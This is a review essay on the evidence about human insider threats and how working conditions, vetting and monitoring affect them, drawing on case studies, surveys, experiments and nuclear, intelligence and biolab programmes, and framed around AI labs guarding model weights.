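A guard who searched bags would have helped against all but the 11 insiders who memorised secrets. Technology could do little to stop those 11, so employers had to rely mostly on loyalty, and AI labs have the same difficulty with ideas that fit in a researcher's head. PERSEREC's research covers decades in which offices kept their secrets on paper, so the 73% figure is weak evidence of how somebody would steal a two-terabyte file of model weights.

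### Management failings in British cases

The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI), NPSA's predecessor, carried out the main British study. It reviewed insider acts from the UK and overseas to understand how and why they happened and what could have prevented them (CPNI, *Reducing Insider Risk*).

CPNI classed about three-quarters of the cases as self-initiated, meaning that the employee saw an opportunity and acted on it. Outsiders recruited a smaller group of existing employees, and only a few people had taken the job in order to do harm. Outsiders also recruited or induced only a minority (14%) of the malicious insiders in the Software Engineering Institute's American collection. Neither collection offers much reassurance to an organisation that foreign intelligence services are actively targeting, because the mix of insiders there may be quite different.

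CPNI's study lists several organisational failings. Managers failed to deal with problems at work, including grievances against the organisation. Senior leaders were unaware of the risk from their own people, and nobody at the top was accountable for it. Policies were unclear. CPNI also found weak security cultures, poor communication between departments, superficial checks on recruits, little use of audit records and missing security controls. Only the first of these failings is clearly about how an employer treats its staff. Most of the others are signs of a badly run organisation, and an employer could fix them without making its staff any happier.

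NPSA says that many of the insiders showed some disaffection. In some cases this was the main reason for the act, while in others the employee was simply disengaged and felt no commitment to the organisation. The mild end of this range would include a good part of most workforces.

Digitalisation World's *The insider threat* gives figures for 120 cases that appear to be CPNI's. The primary motive was money in 47% of cases, ideology in 20%, a desire for recognition in 14%, and loyalty to friends, family or country in another 14%. Revenge accounted for 6%, which is close to the 4.6% of American insiders whom the Software Engineering Institute identified as disgruntled. NPSA itself says that dissatisfaction played a role in "many" cases, so Digitalisation World's statement that it played a role in all 120 is probably a mistake.

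These figures may be compatible if disaffection weakens a person's restraint, so that they act on another motive. An accountant with debts may never consider stealing while she likes her employer. If she stops caring about the company, the same debts become a reason to steal, and an investigator will record her motive as money. The workplace would then matter more than the 6% suggests. But the figures fit equally well with thieves complaining about their jobs no more than other employees do.

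Whitty (2021), in *Developing a conceptual model for insider threat*, gives reason to doubt that any one explanation will cover most insiders. She assembled 99 British cases by interviewing investigators, security and personnel managers, and line managers and co-workers who had known the insider. Besides the disgruntled employee, she found types such as the show-off, the career criminal and the addict, and what led to the attack differed between types. Better management is unlikely to reform a career criminal. It might help an addict get treatment, though Shaw warns that therapy has failed to prevent insider acts in many cases.

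### Friendly with colleagues, estranged from the employer

Most of these collections group all kinds of unhappiness at work together. Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016) tried to separate them in *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*. They used public sources to examine three incidents in which disgruntled insiders had deliberately done harm. They rated each insider from −2 to +2 on three scales: engagement with the job, perceived organisational support, and connectedness with colleagues. A support score of −2, for example, meant that the insider saw the organisation as antagonistic. The raters scored the early, middle and late periods of each incident separately and wrote down their reasons.

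Perceived support was negative in all three incidents, though not always extremely so. Engagement was negative in two, but the other insider seemed fairly absorbed in the job while working against the employer. In their chart, Moore and colleagues rate connectedness as negative only for the second insider, but they contradict this in their text, where they describe both the second and third as staying on fairly good terms with co-workers while betraying their organisation and country.

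If the pattern holds more widely, team lunches and interesting projects might not fix the main problem, because a person can enjoy the work and like their colleagues while believing that the institution has treated them badly. The pattern would also help to explain why colleagues so often vouch for an insider.

Three incidents can't establish a pattern, as Moore and colleagues acknowledge, but the way they chose the incidents is a bigger problem. They looked only for insiders whose disgruntlement had led to the harm, and people with a grudge against their employer will almost by definition feel that it doesn't support them. The ratings on the other two scales are more informative, because the selection didn't guarantee that a disgruntled insider would be engaged or friendly.

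### What case studies can't settle

Every collection of insider cases depends on somebody having noticed the harm. In *Insider Threats*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2005) made this objection to the Secret Service study soon after it came out. He pointed out that a disrupted network is far easier to notice than a theft, and said he would worry more about less obvious attacks. A company will certainly notice an angry administrator who wipes the servers on his last day, but it may not notice a calm one who copies a file and stays for another three years. Case collections therefore probably contain too many resentful, erratic people, which makes the workplace look more important than it is. This distortion is serious for an AI lab, because it has most reason to fear quiet theft.

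Hindsight also distorts how these cases are read. A researcher who knows that someone became a spy will see an old quarrel with a supervisor as a warning sign, but would think nothing of the same quarrel in a loyal employee's file. Likewise, anyone who asks what a company could have done to prevent a theft will find something. The critical path model is especially prone to this because its categories are so broad. Shaw and Sellers also apply it to Benedict Arnold, the American general who defected to the British in 1780, citing his daredevil streak, war injuries, lawsuits and petulant letters to Congress. A model that fits so many people in hindsight may not identify many traitors in advance. Shaw and Sellers themselves write that the ability to predict who will do harm is not well established.

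The crime may also cause some of the unhappiness. Of the 24 spies in the study of alcohol problems, nine said they drank more while spying. Moore and colleagues found that engagement, perceived support and connectedness all declined as the three incidents went on. Growing alienation may have led the insiders to do more harm. But living a double life is stressful, and someone betraying an employer has a motive to decide that the employer deserves it.

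The most serious gap, which Band and colleagues pointed out, is that researchers don't know how common the same troubles are among staff who did no harm. PERSEREC's 200 or so spies came from a population of more than 20 million people with security clearances, and many of the others must have had debts, divorces and terrible managers too. Finding that 92% of spies had a bad experience at work would explain almost nothing if 90% of their colleagues had one over the same years, but it would be an important clue if only 40% did. None of the collections includes the figure for colleagues.

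In a pilot study, the critical path's developers used the model to score three groups: employees with a clean record, people referred for investigation, and known offenders from old files. The average scores were 14.8, 27.0 and 51.7, in the expected order. However, investigators examine an offender's life much more closely than anyone examines an ordinary employee's, so the offenders' files would have contained more to score. The total also combines childhood, personality and debts with the employer's conduct, so it can't show how much the workplace contributed.

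Moore and colleagues call a matched comparison within one organisation the gold standard, but they chose not to ask people about their own offences. Few would answer honestly, and those who did might face an investigation.

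## What do surveys and experiments show?

Moore and colleagues avoided this problem by questioning people who investigate misconduct instead of people who might have committed it. In August 2016 they surveyed professionals who set up and run insider risk programmes. They asked how well supported the organisation's staff felt, and how often staff stole data or sabotaged systems. The survey was small. Psychologists have studied ordinary misconduct at work in much larger samples, and a few researchers have run experiments, but hardly any of these measured security.

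### A survey of 23 organisations

The professionals belonged to a group that shares information about insider threats. The group had about 90 member organisations, according to Moore (2017) in *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives in Reducing Insider Threat*. Twenty-three of them gave usable replies, with one person answering on behalf of each.

Respondents rated 36 statements about perceived organisational support, such as whether the organisation would forgive an honest mistake or ignore a complaint. Another 20 covered fairness: whether pay and workloads were fair, whether managers made decisions without bias and allowed appeals, and whether they treated people with respect. Both questionnaires already existed, but Moore and colleagues reworded them in the third person because respondents had to estimate how their coworkers felt. There was no standard questionnaire on computer-related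 misconduct, so the researchers wrote one about theft and sabotage, which they didn't have the resources to pilot.

They then averaged each organisation's scores and fitted a line through the 23 points, using a method that allows for error in both measurements. The slope for support was −1.04, so an organisation that scored one point higher on support (on a five-point scale) scored, on average, about one point lower on misbehaviour. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2.71 to −0.41, which excludes zero but leaves the slope's size very uncertain. The slope for fairness was −0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.78 to −0.12).

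Moore and colleagues were surprised that fairness seemed to matter less than support. They suggest that the support questionnaire did better because it covers fairness as well as things like communication and helpful supervision. But the difference may not be real, since the two intervals overlap and a flatter slope can mean that the scores were more spread out.

Only five of the 23 respondents answered every question. For the item about plagiarising a co-worker, 65% gave no usable answer. People who couldn't say whether anyone had wiretapped had typically worked there about five years less than those who could. The researchers used software to fill the gaps with plausible values.

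A bigger problem is that the same person judged both the mood and the misconduct. A security manager who dislikes her employer may assume that her colleagues feel neglected and that they steal. Misconduct could also worsen the mood. After a theft, a company might start searching bags and reading emails, and staff would then feel less supported. Moore and colleagues warn that their results don't generalise to other organisations, and say that more research is needed to establish that good attitudes reduce misbehaviour. In his 2017 presentation, Moore listed an experiment on cause and effect as future work.

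### A simulation that assumes its answer

The team also built a computer simulation, which Moore describes in *Modeling the Influence of Positive Incentives on Insider Threat Risk Reduction*. It follows an imaginary organisation of about 1,000 people, of whom 55% are satisfied with their employer and 45% are not, in line with a survey of US federal employees. Some of the dissatisfied staff become disgruntled, and this group makes up 18% of the workforce. Each year, 0.2% of the disgruntled staff attack the organisation, which produces about six incidents in 20 years. When Moore made satisfied staff become dissatisfied half as fast and dissatisfied staff recover 50% faster, the number of incidents fell by half.

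Moore says this shouldn't be surprising, because the model is linear. The team assumed that dissatisfaction leads to disgruntlement and that a fixed share of disgruntled people attack, so a happier workforce was bound to produce fewer attacks in the model. The simulation illustrates the idea but can't test it, because it would give the same result even if satisfaction made no difference to insider attacks in real organisations.

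Some of the inputs are also doubtful. The 18% comes from Gallup's estimate of how many employees are "actively disengaged", a group it described as more or less out to damage their company, though many of them may just be bored. The 0.2% attack rate is an assumption, and doubling it would double the estimated number of incidents.

Moore assumed that each ordinary piece of misconduct costs $500 and each insider attack costs $1 million. On these figures, the improvement in satisfaction cut annual costs from $6 million to $4.5 million. Halving the number of attacks, from about 0.3 a year, saved only $150,000, a tenth of the total saving, and the rest came from staff wasting less time. An AI lab could lose far more than $1 million in one theft, which would make preventing attacks the main benefit. However, the model includes only disgruntled insiders, so it can't estimate how much a lab would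 save on spies who were never unhappy.

### Support, fairness and ordinary misconduct

*Perceived organizational support* (Kurtessis, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2017) is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many others. It estimates how support relates to many attitudes and behaviours, including counterproductive work behaviour. The results are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship.

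Kurtessis and colleagues found a correlation of −0.21 between perceived support and misbehaviour towards the employer, across 14 samples totalling 4,315 people. For misbehaviour towards individuals, such as colleagues, it was −0.19. These are weak relationships. Suppose a company ranks 1,000 employees by how supported they feel and by how badly they behave. With a correlation of −0.21, the better-supported half would contain about 216 of the 500 worst-behaved people, compared with about 250 if support and behaviour were unrelated.

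Unhappy people giving gloomy answers to every question probably don't explain the whole relationship. In most of the samples, employees rated their own misconduct, and the correlation was −0.22. In three samples, supervisors rated it instead, and the correlation was still −0.18. These three samples are better evidence than the 2016 survey because different people judged the support and the misconduct. But supervisors can only rate what they see, and an employee who steals files will try to hide it.

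Kurtessis and colleagues expected poor support to lead to more misconduct against the employer than against individuals, but the difference was not significant. They suggest that many employees hold back because an organisation has considerable power to punish them. If so, command-and-control measures already prevent some of the harm that bad treatment would otherwise cause, and a lab that relaxed these measures might see more of that harm.

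Research on fairness gives similar results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Relationship Between Organizational Citizenship Behavior and Counterproductive Work Behavior* (Dalal, 2005) found that misbehaviour had a correlation of about −0.25 with fairness and about −0.37 with job satisfaction.

Weak correlations could still matter for serious harm. Suppose all misconduct lies on one bell curve, from long lunches to espionage, and only the most extreme one in 740 people do something grave. With a correlation of −0.21, grave acts would be about four times as common among people who feel poorly supported (one standard deviation below average) as among those who feel well supported (one above). This is the most favourable reading of the figures for preventing espionage through better management. It assumes that spies are an extreme version of people who waste company time. That may be true of some saboteurs,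 but it is certainly not true of planted employees, and nobody has the data to tell whether it is true of the rest.

### Job satisfaction and insider threats

Safa and Abroshan (2025), in *Effect of Organizational Factors on the Mitigation of Information Security Insider Threats*, analysed questionnaires from 482 people at several British companies, mainly in business, education and insurance. Staff who were satisfied with their jobs and felt secure in them had better attitudes towards protecting information, as did staff who valued their security training. Perceived organisational support had a smaller effect, which fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.061, where the usual cutoff is 0.05).

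This appears to contradict Moore and colleagues, who treat support as the foundation. But the two questionnaires divide up the same feelings differently. Safa and Abroshan measured satisfaction with statements such as "My employer respects me for my work", and support with statements such as "My employer values my contribution". Few employees would agree with one and reject the other. In the raw data, satisfaction and support each had a correlation of 0.74 with self-reported secure behaviour. When two measures overlap this much, a statistical model that includes both may attribute most of the effect to one of them largely by chance.

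A correlation of 0.74 is suspiciously high, more than three times what Kurtessis and colleagues found for misconduct. Safa and Abroshan measured insider threats by asking people whether they agreed with statements such as "I do not abuse my legitimate access to systems", which scored an average of 4.48 out of 5. Employees who want to make a good impression will agree with this and also say that they like their jobs, which could inflate the correlation.

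The article is also inconsistent. One sentence lists job satisfaction among the factors that failed the test, but the table of results and the conclusions list it as having passed. Another factor, the cost of leaving the company, is marked "not supported" despite a p-value of 0.027, which would normally count as significant. The study provides little evidence for or against a link between support and insider threats.

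Security research often relies on attitudes and intentions, which tends to exaggerate effects. Outside security, Kurtessis and colleagues found that support had a correlation of −0.50 with wanting to leave an employer, but only −0.21 with actually leaving. Many people who mean to resign never do, and many who say they would never break a security rule probably will when they are busy.

### Stress, burnout and security rules

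The argument that poor working conditions weaken security by exhausting people depends on two claims. The first is that poor conditions exhaust people. There is good evidence that the two go together. Kurtessis and colleagues found a correlation of −0.46 between support and burnout, and almost the same correlation between support and emotional exhaustion in a larger set of 22 samples. The second claim is that exhausted people are worse at security, and there is less evidence for this.

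The best-known figures come from *The Burnout Breach* (1Password, 2021), which reported that 59% of burnt-out employees followed their company's security rules, compared with 80% of other employees. 1Password sells password managers, so it benefits when employers worry about careless staff. The survey also relied on employees' own reports of their burnout and rule-following. Burnt-out employees may be more willing to admit breaking rules, or may feel burnt out partly because the rules are tiresome.

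*Why Employees Violate Cybersecurity Policies* (Posey and Shoss, 2022) used a better design, in which 330 remote workers reported their stress and rule-breaking every working day for two weeks. This allowed each person's more stressful days to be compared with their less stressful ones. Two-thirds broke a security rule at least once, and people were more likely to do so on days when they felt more stressed. A careless personality can't explain this pattern, because personality doesn't change from day to day. A heavy workload could still have caused both the stress and the rule-breaking.

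The participants' reasons also support the view that most insiders mean no harm. In 85% of cases they broke a rule to get their work done, to get something they needed or to help a colleague. Only 3% of the violations were malicious. Some of the stress came from the security rules, which staff worried would slow them down. A lab that responds to such violations by adding rules could therefore end up with more violations.

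For *Understanding Employee Responses to Stressful Information Security Requirements*, D'Arcy, Herath and Shoss (2014) surveyed 539 employees and found that people who felt overloaded or confused by security requirements were more ready to make excuses for breaking them. An engineer might tell himself that everyone shares passwords, or that it has never harmed anyone. Psychologists call this moral disengagement, and it lets people break a rule without thinking less of themselves.

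### How codes of conduct can backfire

Whole organisations can share such excuses. In *The suspension of morality in organisations*, Fida, Skovgaard-Smith and colleagues (2025) developed a questionnaire to measure how far an organisation's members share them. Respondents say, for instance, whether people at work think questionable shortcuts are fine because nobody has proved that they do harm. The researchers gave a short version to 3,050 workers at 113 Italian companies. They also asked a manager at each company whether it had a code of conduct and formal, anonymous channels for reporting wrongdoing.

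Fida and colleagues expected companies with reporting channels or a code of conduct to have fewer shared excuses. Companies with reporting channels did, but companies with a code of conduct had more shared excuses than companies without one.

Rosalind Searle, an organisational psychologist at the University of Glasgow who worked on the study, thinks a code can become a substitute for action. On CREST's podcast *In Pursuit of Insider Risk*, she said that once managers have a written code, they feel they have dealt with the problem and carry on as before. Paul Martin, the other guest, added that staff feel alienated when their managers' behaviour doesn't match the official words. Searle also said that informal reporting routes work better than codes, but her study didn't test this because it asked only about formal routes.

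The evidence supports little more than the claim that a code can backfire. A company may write a code in response to a scandal, in which case the bad behaviour came first. Large companies may also be more likely both to have codes and to have staff who feel that nobody is responsible for anything. The finding also depends on the statistical model. Companies with a code usually had reporting channels too, and neither had a statistically significant correlation with shared excuses on its own. The effects appeared when Fida and colleagues put both into one model. This suggests that the worst combination is a code with no safe way to report people who break it.

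In another part of the study, Fida and colleagues questioned 301 British workers about the excuses common in their organisations, and ten months later asked 199 of them about their own misconduct. People who had reported more shared excuses at the start admitted to more misconduct at the end, even after the researchers allowed for each person's own tendency to make excuses. Shared excuses explained only an extra 3% of the differences in misconduct between people. The researchers hadn't asked about misconduct the first time, so some workers may already have been misbehaving when they described their colleagues as no better than themselves.

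### Pay cuts and theft

To show that treatment causes misconduct, researchers need to change how an employer treats its workers and then measure how the workers behave. Greenberg (1990) came close in *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity*. A manufacturer that had lost contracts cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of its plants. At one, an executive explained the reasons at length, showed workers the figures and said how sorry he was. At the other, management announced the cut in a short meeting with little explanation or sympathy. A third plant kept its normal pay.

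Greenberg measured theft using company records of missing tools and supplies, so he didn't have to rely on employees to report their own stealing. Theft rose at both plants that cut pay, but it rose much more at the one that explained the cut poorly. When pay returned to normal, theft fell.

The pay cut was the same at both plants, so the difference seems to come from how managers treated people when they delivered the news. This supports the argument that fair treatment prevents grievances from turning into harm. It is also encouraging for employers, because an honest explanation costs very little. But even workers who received the full explanation stole more than before.

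The study's main weakness is that it covered only three plants. If the plant with the curt announcement also had a more easy-going storekeeper or an angrier union, Greenberg couldn't have separated that from the effect of the explanation. He addressed this in a laboratory experiment, *Stealing in the Name of Justice* (1993). He paid some students less than he had promised for a clerical task, varied how well and how kindly he explained the underpayment, and then let them take their own pay from a pile of money when nobody appeared to be watching. Underpaid students who received a good explanation and some sympathy stole less.

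These experiments concern small thefts by people who had just lost money. Someone who takes a box of drill bits may feel they are owed it. A senior researcher at an AI lab, who may be paid millions, seems unlikely to steal model weights for that reason. But she could feel cheated in other ways, for instance if the lab gave her project to a rival team without telling her why. Greenberg's results suggest that how an employer explains such a decision can matter as well as the decision itself.

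### Trials of better working conditions

No one seems to have run a trial that improved working conditions and counted insider incidents, though such a trial would settle much of the argument. The closest substitutes come from health care, where safety rules play a role similar to that of security rules.

Hammer, Johnson and colleagues (2016) describe one of these trials in *Intervention Effects on Safety Compliance and Citizenship Behaviors*. They randomly divided 30 American care facilities into two groups. In one group, supervisors learned to give staff more support with family life, and staff gained more control over their working time. The researchers surveyed 1,524 employees before the programme and again after six and 12 months. At six months, staff in the programme reported following safety rules about as well as before, while staff at the other facilities reported following them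 less well.

Random assignment makes this experiment stronger evidence of causation than any of the surveys. However, the programme didn't measurably improve the things that were meant to make it work, such as support from supervisors and staff's control over their own time. The effect on safety may therefore have had another cause, such as staff noticing that somebody was taking an interest in them, so a lab couldn't be sure which part of the programme to copy.

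Two hospital trials tested whether rested people make fewer mistakes, using observed errors instead of questionnaires. *Effect of Reducing Interns' Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors in Intensive Care Units* (Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues, 2004) compared a traditional schedule, which included shifts of 24 hours or more, with a shorter one. The junior doctors made 36% more serious errors on the traditional schedule. The researchers counted errors per day of patient care, so the difference wasn't simply due to doctors working longer.

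Landrigan and another team got the opposite result at six children's intensive care units, where doctors on shorter shifts made serious errors more often (*Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts*, 2020). The hospitals had cut the hours without cutting the work by as much, so each doctor looked after more patients at a time. The difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this. A lab could make the same mistake by banning weekend work without moving the launch date. Its engineers would be better rested, but they would have more to do each hour and might take more shortcuts.

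### Why direct proof is scarce

Serious insider incidents are so rare that a trial would need a very large number of people. Suppose an organisation has one serious incident per 1,000 staff a year, and researchers want to know whether better management can halve that rate. They would randomly assign staff to two groups, improve management for one, and count the incidents in each over a year.

The number of incidents in a group will vary by chance. The researchers need groups large enough for the real difference to stand out from this variation. A standard approximation for rare events gives the number of people in each group:

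n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (r₁ + r₂) ÷ (r₁ − r₂)²

Here r₁ and r₂ are the yearly incident rates per person in the two groups. The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, meaning the chance of finding a difference when there is none. The value 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning the chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With rates of 0.001 and 0.0005:

n = 7.84 × 0.0015 ÷ 0.00000025 ≈ 47,000

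So the trial needs about 47,000 people in each group, or 94,000 in total. Even then, the researchers would expect only about 47 incidents in one group and 24 in the other. With 1,000 people in each group, they would expect one incident or none in each, and could learn almost nothing.

An AI lab with 5,000 staff would have to run the trial for about 19 years to collect as much data. Several labs could run it jointly, but they would have to share details of their worst security failures with competitors.

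A real trial would probably need more people. In Moore's simulation, the rate is about 0.3 incidents per 1,000 staff a year. Detecting a 50% drop from that rate would take about 157,000 people in each group. If investigators find only half of the incidents, the trial has to be twice as large.

Researchers also can't give one engineer a fair manager and the engineer at the next desk an unfair one, so they would have to assign fair or unfair management to whole departments or companies. People in the same department share a boss, a building and often grievances, so 1,000 of them provide less information than 1,000 people chosen separately. To compensate, statisticians multiply the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of people in each department and ρ measures how alike they are. With departments of 1,000 people, a ρ of just 0.001 roughly doubles the required sample.

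Even a large experiment can mislead if better treatment makes staff more willing to report trouble. Investigators would then discover a larger share of the incidents in the better-treated group, so the programme could prevent half the harm and still appear to have had no effect.

### What researchers measure instead

Researchers therefore use events that happen more often. Suppose 10% of staff enter their password on a fake login page when the security team sends a test email, and that better conditions would cut this to 5%. By the same formula, a trial would need only about 470 people in each group, and a single lab could run it within a few months.

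Trials with this kind of outcome already exist, but they test training rather than working conditions. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten rounds of simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian health system over eight months. The failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower among trained staff than among untrained staff. Researchers could use the same method to compare overworked departments with departments that had just hired more people.

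Computer logs, like Greenberg's records of missing stock, offer a measure that doesn't depend on people answering honestly. A security team could count how often people send files to private accounts, share passwords or leave a folder open to the whole company. A lab could compare these counts before and after a round of redundancies, in teams that lost people and teams that didn't. But staff would have good reason to object if they learned that their employer was using their file transfers to study their morale, and the study might damage the trust it was meant to measure.

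The closer a substitute for espionage is to everyday work, the easier it is to measure and the less it resembles espionage. Test emails mainly catch careless and tired people, and logs catch people who bypass rules for convenience. These are good measures for the insiders who cause most incidents, but they are nearly useless for a planted employee, who has every reason to follow the rules, report suspicious emails promptly and give positive answers in staff surveys.

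## How do nuclear, intelligence and biological-research organisations manage insider risk?

Organisations that guard nuclear weapons, state secrets or deadly pathogens can't wait for a perfect trial before they act on insider risk, because a single insider could do them enormous harm. According to Bunn and Sagan, an insider carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. Governments have spent decades building programmes that combine vetting, monitoring and support for staff. The mix varies a great deal between programmes, as does how much an AI lab could copy.

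### Security culture at nuclear sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which advises governments on nuclear security, published its model of a good security culture in *Nuclear Security Culture* (2008). The model starts with beliefs, above all that the threat is real and that security matters. Principles such as leadership and personal responsibility build on these beliefs, and management systems such as training and clear duties put the principles into practice. The result should show in how people behave. Procedures won't keep guards alert for long if they privately think nobody would attack their site.

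The IAEA lists 30 characteristics of a strong security culture, with indicators that a site can use to check for each. Gariazzo (2019), in *Nuclear Security Culture Self Assessment Tools*, counted 120 indicators in the 2008 guide and 300 in a draft of later guidance. The IAEA published the final version as *Self-assessment of Nuclear Security Culture in Facilities and Activities* (2017). A site that follows it surveys its staff, interviews some of them, reviews its own records and observes people at work. Using several methods helps catch flattering answers. For example, 90% of staff may say in a survey that they would stop a stranger without a badge, but an observer may see staff hold the door open for one.

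The IAEA warns that a site with the right technology is still vulnerable if it underestimates the human factor. Bunn saw an example at a Russian nuclear institute in the mid-2000s. Two radiation detectors, one American and one Russian, monitored the corridor to a vault of weapons-grade material. On Thursdays the building next door released enough radiation to set off the more sensitive American detector. Staff switched it off on those days, so every employee knew that Thursday was the best day for a theft.

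This model covers security culture much more than organisational health. Sites may not use it at all, since Bunn and Sagan found in 2014 that regulators in most countries, including the United States, didn't require any programme to assess or improve security culture.

### Yearly checks on people who handle weapons

The US Department of Energy, which is responsible for building and maintaining the country's nuclear weapons, monitors individuals much more closely. Its Human Reliability Program covers people who work with nuclear explosives, have access to the most sensitive quantities of plutonium or enriched uranium, or know the weak points in how the department transports them. The department's *What Is the HRP?* explains the routine.

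Suppose a technician at a weapons plant, already cleared for top secret information, joins the programme. Every year a doctor examines her, a psychologist interviews her and her supervisor reviews her reliability. Every third year she also takes a psychological test. She must take unannounced drug and alcohol tests at least once a year. She must also tell the programme's medical staff about any condition that needs treatment, and report colleagues whose behaviour worries her. If she is off sick for five days in a row, she needs a recommendation from the programme's doctor or psychologist before she returns.

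The regulations, reproduced by the legal publisher FindLaw, give the supervisor a long list of signs to look for. These include deceit, threats, heavy drinking and repeated money trouble, but also depression, moodiness and seeming to be under unusual stress. If the supervisor reasonably believes the technician is unreliable, he must stop her sensitive work at once, bar her from the area and notify the programme's management within 24 hours.

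Removing a worker from her duties is only a precaution, and is not in itself a reason to cut her pay or benefits. An official can reinstate her, keep her off those duties while she completes treatment, or revoke her certification, in which case she can ask for a hearing. The Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2018) clarified the procedures and burden of proof at these hearings.

This temporary removal is probably the programme's most useful feature. If a supervisor's only choices are to dismiss someone or do nothing, he will often do nothing. Chelsea Manning kept her access to classified systems after a violent episode. These rules would have required her supervisor to suspend it. Colleagues may also be more willing to report a friend's drinking if he will keep his salary. But the technician still loses work she values, and some people may hide depression to avoid losing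 it.

The department also tries to keep the programme small. Before managers add certain posts to it, they have to consider whether other controls would be enough. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors, describes one such control. People responsible for a nuclear explosive must have an unobstructed view of each other or of the device, so the department doesn't depend entirely on any one person being well and honest.

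### Monitoring people with access to classified information

After Manning's leak, President Obama ordered every federal agency with access to classified information to set up an insider threat programme. The new National Insider Threat Task Force wrote 26 minimum standards for these programmes in 2012. Its latest advice is the *Insider Threat Guide* (2024).

Agencies must be able to record keystrokes, capture screens, read emails and chats, and copy the files people use on classified networks. A central team, usually called a hub, combines this with other records, such as travel, security violations, performance reviews and lie detector results. The task force also lists mental health records and equal opportunity complaints as useful personnel information.

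Combining records can clear people as well as incriminate them. If an analyst prints 400 pages at 11 at night, the hub might find that she works the night shift and has a report due. If it instead found that she was passed over for promotion last week and has just handed in her notice, it would look more closely.

All employees with clearances must take training within 30 days of getting access and every year after that. The task force hopes this will help people who notice a colleague's odd behaviour but don't see what it means or don't know how to report it.

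The standards contain little about supporting staff. The task force says personnel records can reveal "unmet employee expectations", which is close to what psychologists call a broken psychological contract. But the hub uses this information to assess the employee, and no standard obliges a manager to address the disappointment. The guide mentions employee assistance programmes, which offer counselling, mainly as sources of information and places to refer people. In some agencies, a senior official can overrule an assistance programme director who refuses to share information with the hub. This power could discourage employees from seeking help.

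The task force requires agencies to protect privacy and whistleblowers, and it recommends that someone check what the hub's analysts look at. It says that the programmes monitor unusual behaviour rather than people, but this may not reassure employees whose keystrokes the agency records.

### Guidance that gives managers a larger role

Britain's NPSA relies more on managers. Its guidance for employers covers leadership and security culture as well as screening, monitoring and investigations. It treats line managers as the people best placed to notice a change in an employee. To change habits, it recommends explaining why a behaviour matters, making it easy, adapting the workplace to support it, encouraging people who do it and checking the results. If staff leave confidential papers on their desks, for instance, a manager might first find out whether they have enough lockable cabinets. Most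 private employers don't have to follow this advice.

The CERT National Insider Threat Center's *A New Best Practice* (2018) puts even more emphasis on support. The centre is part of the Software Engineering Institute, where Moore developed the idea of positive deterrence. The paper advises employers to pay fairly, publish promotion criteria, set clear expectations and help staff with personal and professional problems, and to do this for everyone without waiting for signs that someone is unhappy. The centre hopes that an insider risk programme could then act as an advocate for staff, who would see its monitoring as more legitimate.

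The centre cites Moore and colleagues' study of three incidents and their survey of 23 organisations, but these can't establish that the practice works. The centre also suggests that workplaces may need a higher proportion of positive incentives if they need creativity and their staff could easily join a competitor. AI labs fit this description well, but neither study tested the suggestion.

### Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

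American scientists need government approval to work with pathogens on an official list. The FBI checks each applicant against databases for things such as serious criminal charges, illegal drug use and past commitment to a mental institution, and repeats the check every three years. Under rules issued in 2012, laboratories with the most dangerous pathogens, including anthrax and Ebola, must also assess each person's suitability before and after granting access. These laboratories must train staff about insider threats and let them report concerns about themselves or their colleagues.

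The laboratories have considerable freedom in how they do this. One might interview a scientist's referees and talk to her supervisor every year, while another might rely on a form. The rules are also more open to foreigners than the clearance system is. Foreign scientists can get approval unless they fall into a prohibited category, such as most nationals of countries the US considers sponsors of terrorism.

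The table gives a rough comparison of these frameworks, judged by what they ask for on paper.

| Framework | Support | Vetting | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA security culture model | Some: training, leadership and recognition | Little | Little: assesses the organisation more than individuals |
| Human Reliability Program | Some: counselling, treatment and removal without automatic loss of pay | Heavy: yearly medical, psychological and security reviews | Heavy: random tests, supervisors and colleagues |
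| US insider threat standards | Little: mainly referrals | Some: uses clearance records | Heavy: computer activity and personnel data |
| NPSA guidance | Some: line managers and encouragement | Some: screening before and during employment | Some: in proportion to the risk of the role |
| CERT practice on positive incentives | Heavy: fair pay, recognition and help | Little: hiring for shared values | None, but meant to accompany it |
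| US pathogen rules | Little | Heavy: FBI checks and suitability reviews | Some: reports by staff and colleagues |

### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, somebody posted at least five letters containing anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. At least 22 people caught anthrax and five died. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a senior scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory. Bunn and Sagan accept this as the best available explanation. They think he wanted to revive interest in anthrax research and in a vaccine he had helped develop, and didn't mean to kill many people.

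Ivins was seriously unwell, and some people knew it. In 2000 he told a former colleague by email that he had paranoid thoughts he couldn't control, and he was also seeing mental health professionals. A panel of experts that reviewed his psychiatric records reported in 2011 that his history would have disqualified him from a clearance if the Army had known about it. The Army could have found out by following up his medical records.

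If Ivins did send the letters, a reliability programme might have prevented the attacks. The Army had none for its biological laboratories in 2001, and introduced one afterwards. A yearly interview might have revealed his condition, although he could have hidden it. Sympathy from colleagues and treatment from doctors weren't enough, because nobody who knew how ill he was had the job of deciding whether he should still handle anthrax.

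There are serious doubts about the FBI's finding. Ivins killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the evidence. The FBI had earlier focused on another scientist, Steven Hatfill. The government later cleared him and paid him a settlement worth nearly $6 million. The FBI had traced the spores to a flask that Ivins kept, but in 2011 a National Research Council committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where they came from. In 2014, Congress's auditors found weaknesses in the FBI's genetic testing. Some of Ivins's former colleagues doubt that he could have made the powder without anyone noticing.

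If Ivins was innocent, the case shows the danger of treating distress as a sign of guilt. An organisation may investigate someone who is ill while the real culprit, who seems well, carries on working. The Army was still wrong to leave someone with uncontrollable paranoid thoughts in charge of anthrax, because he could have made a fatal mistake.

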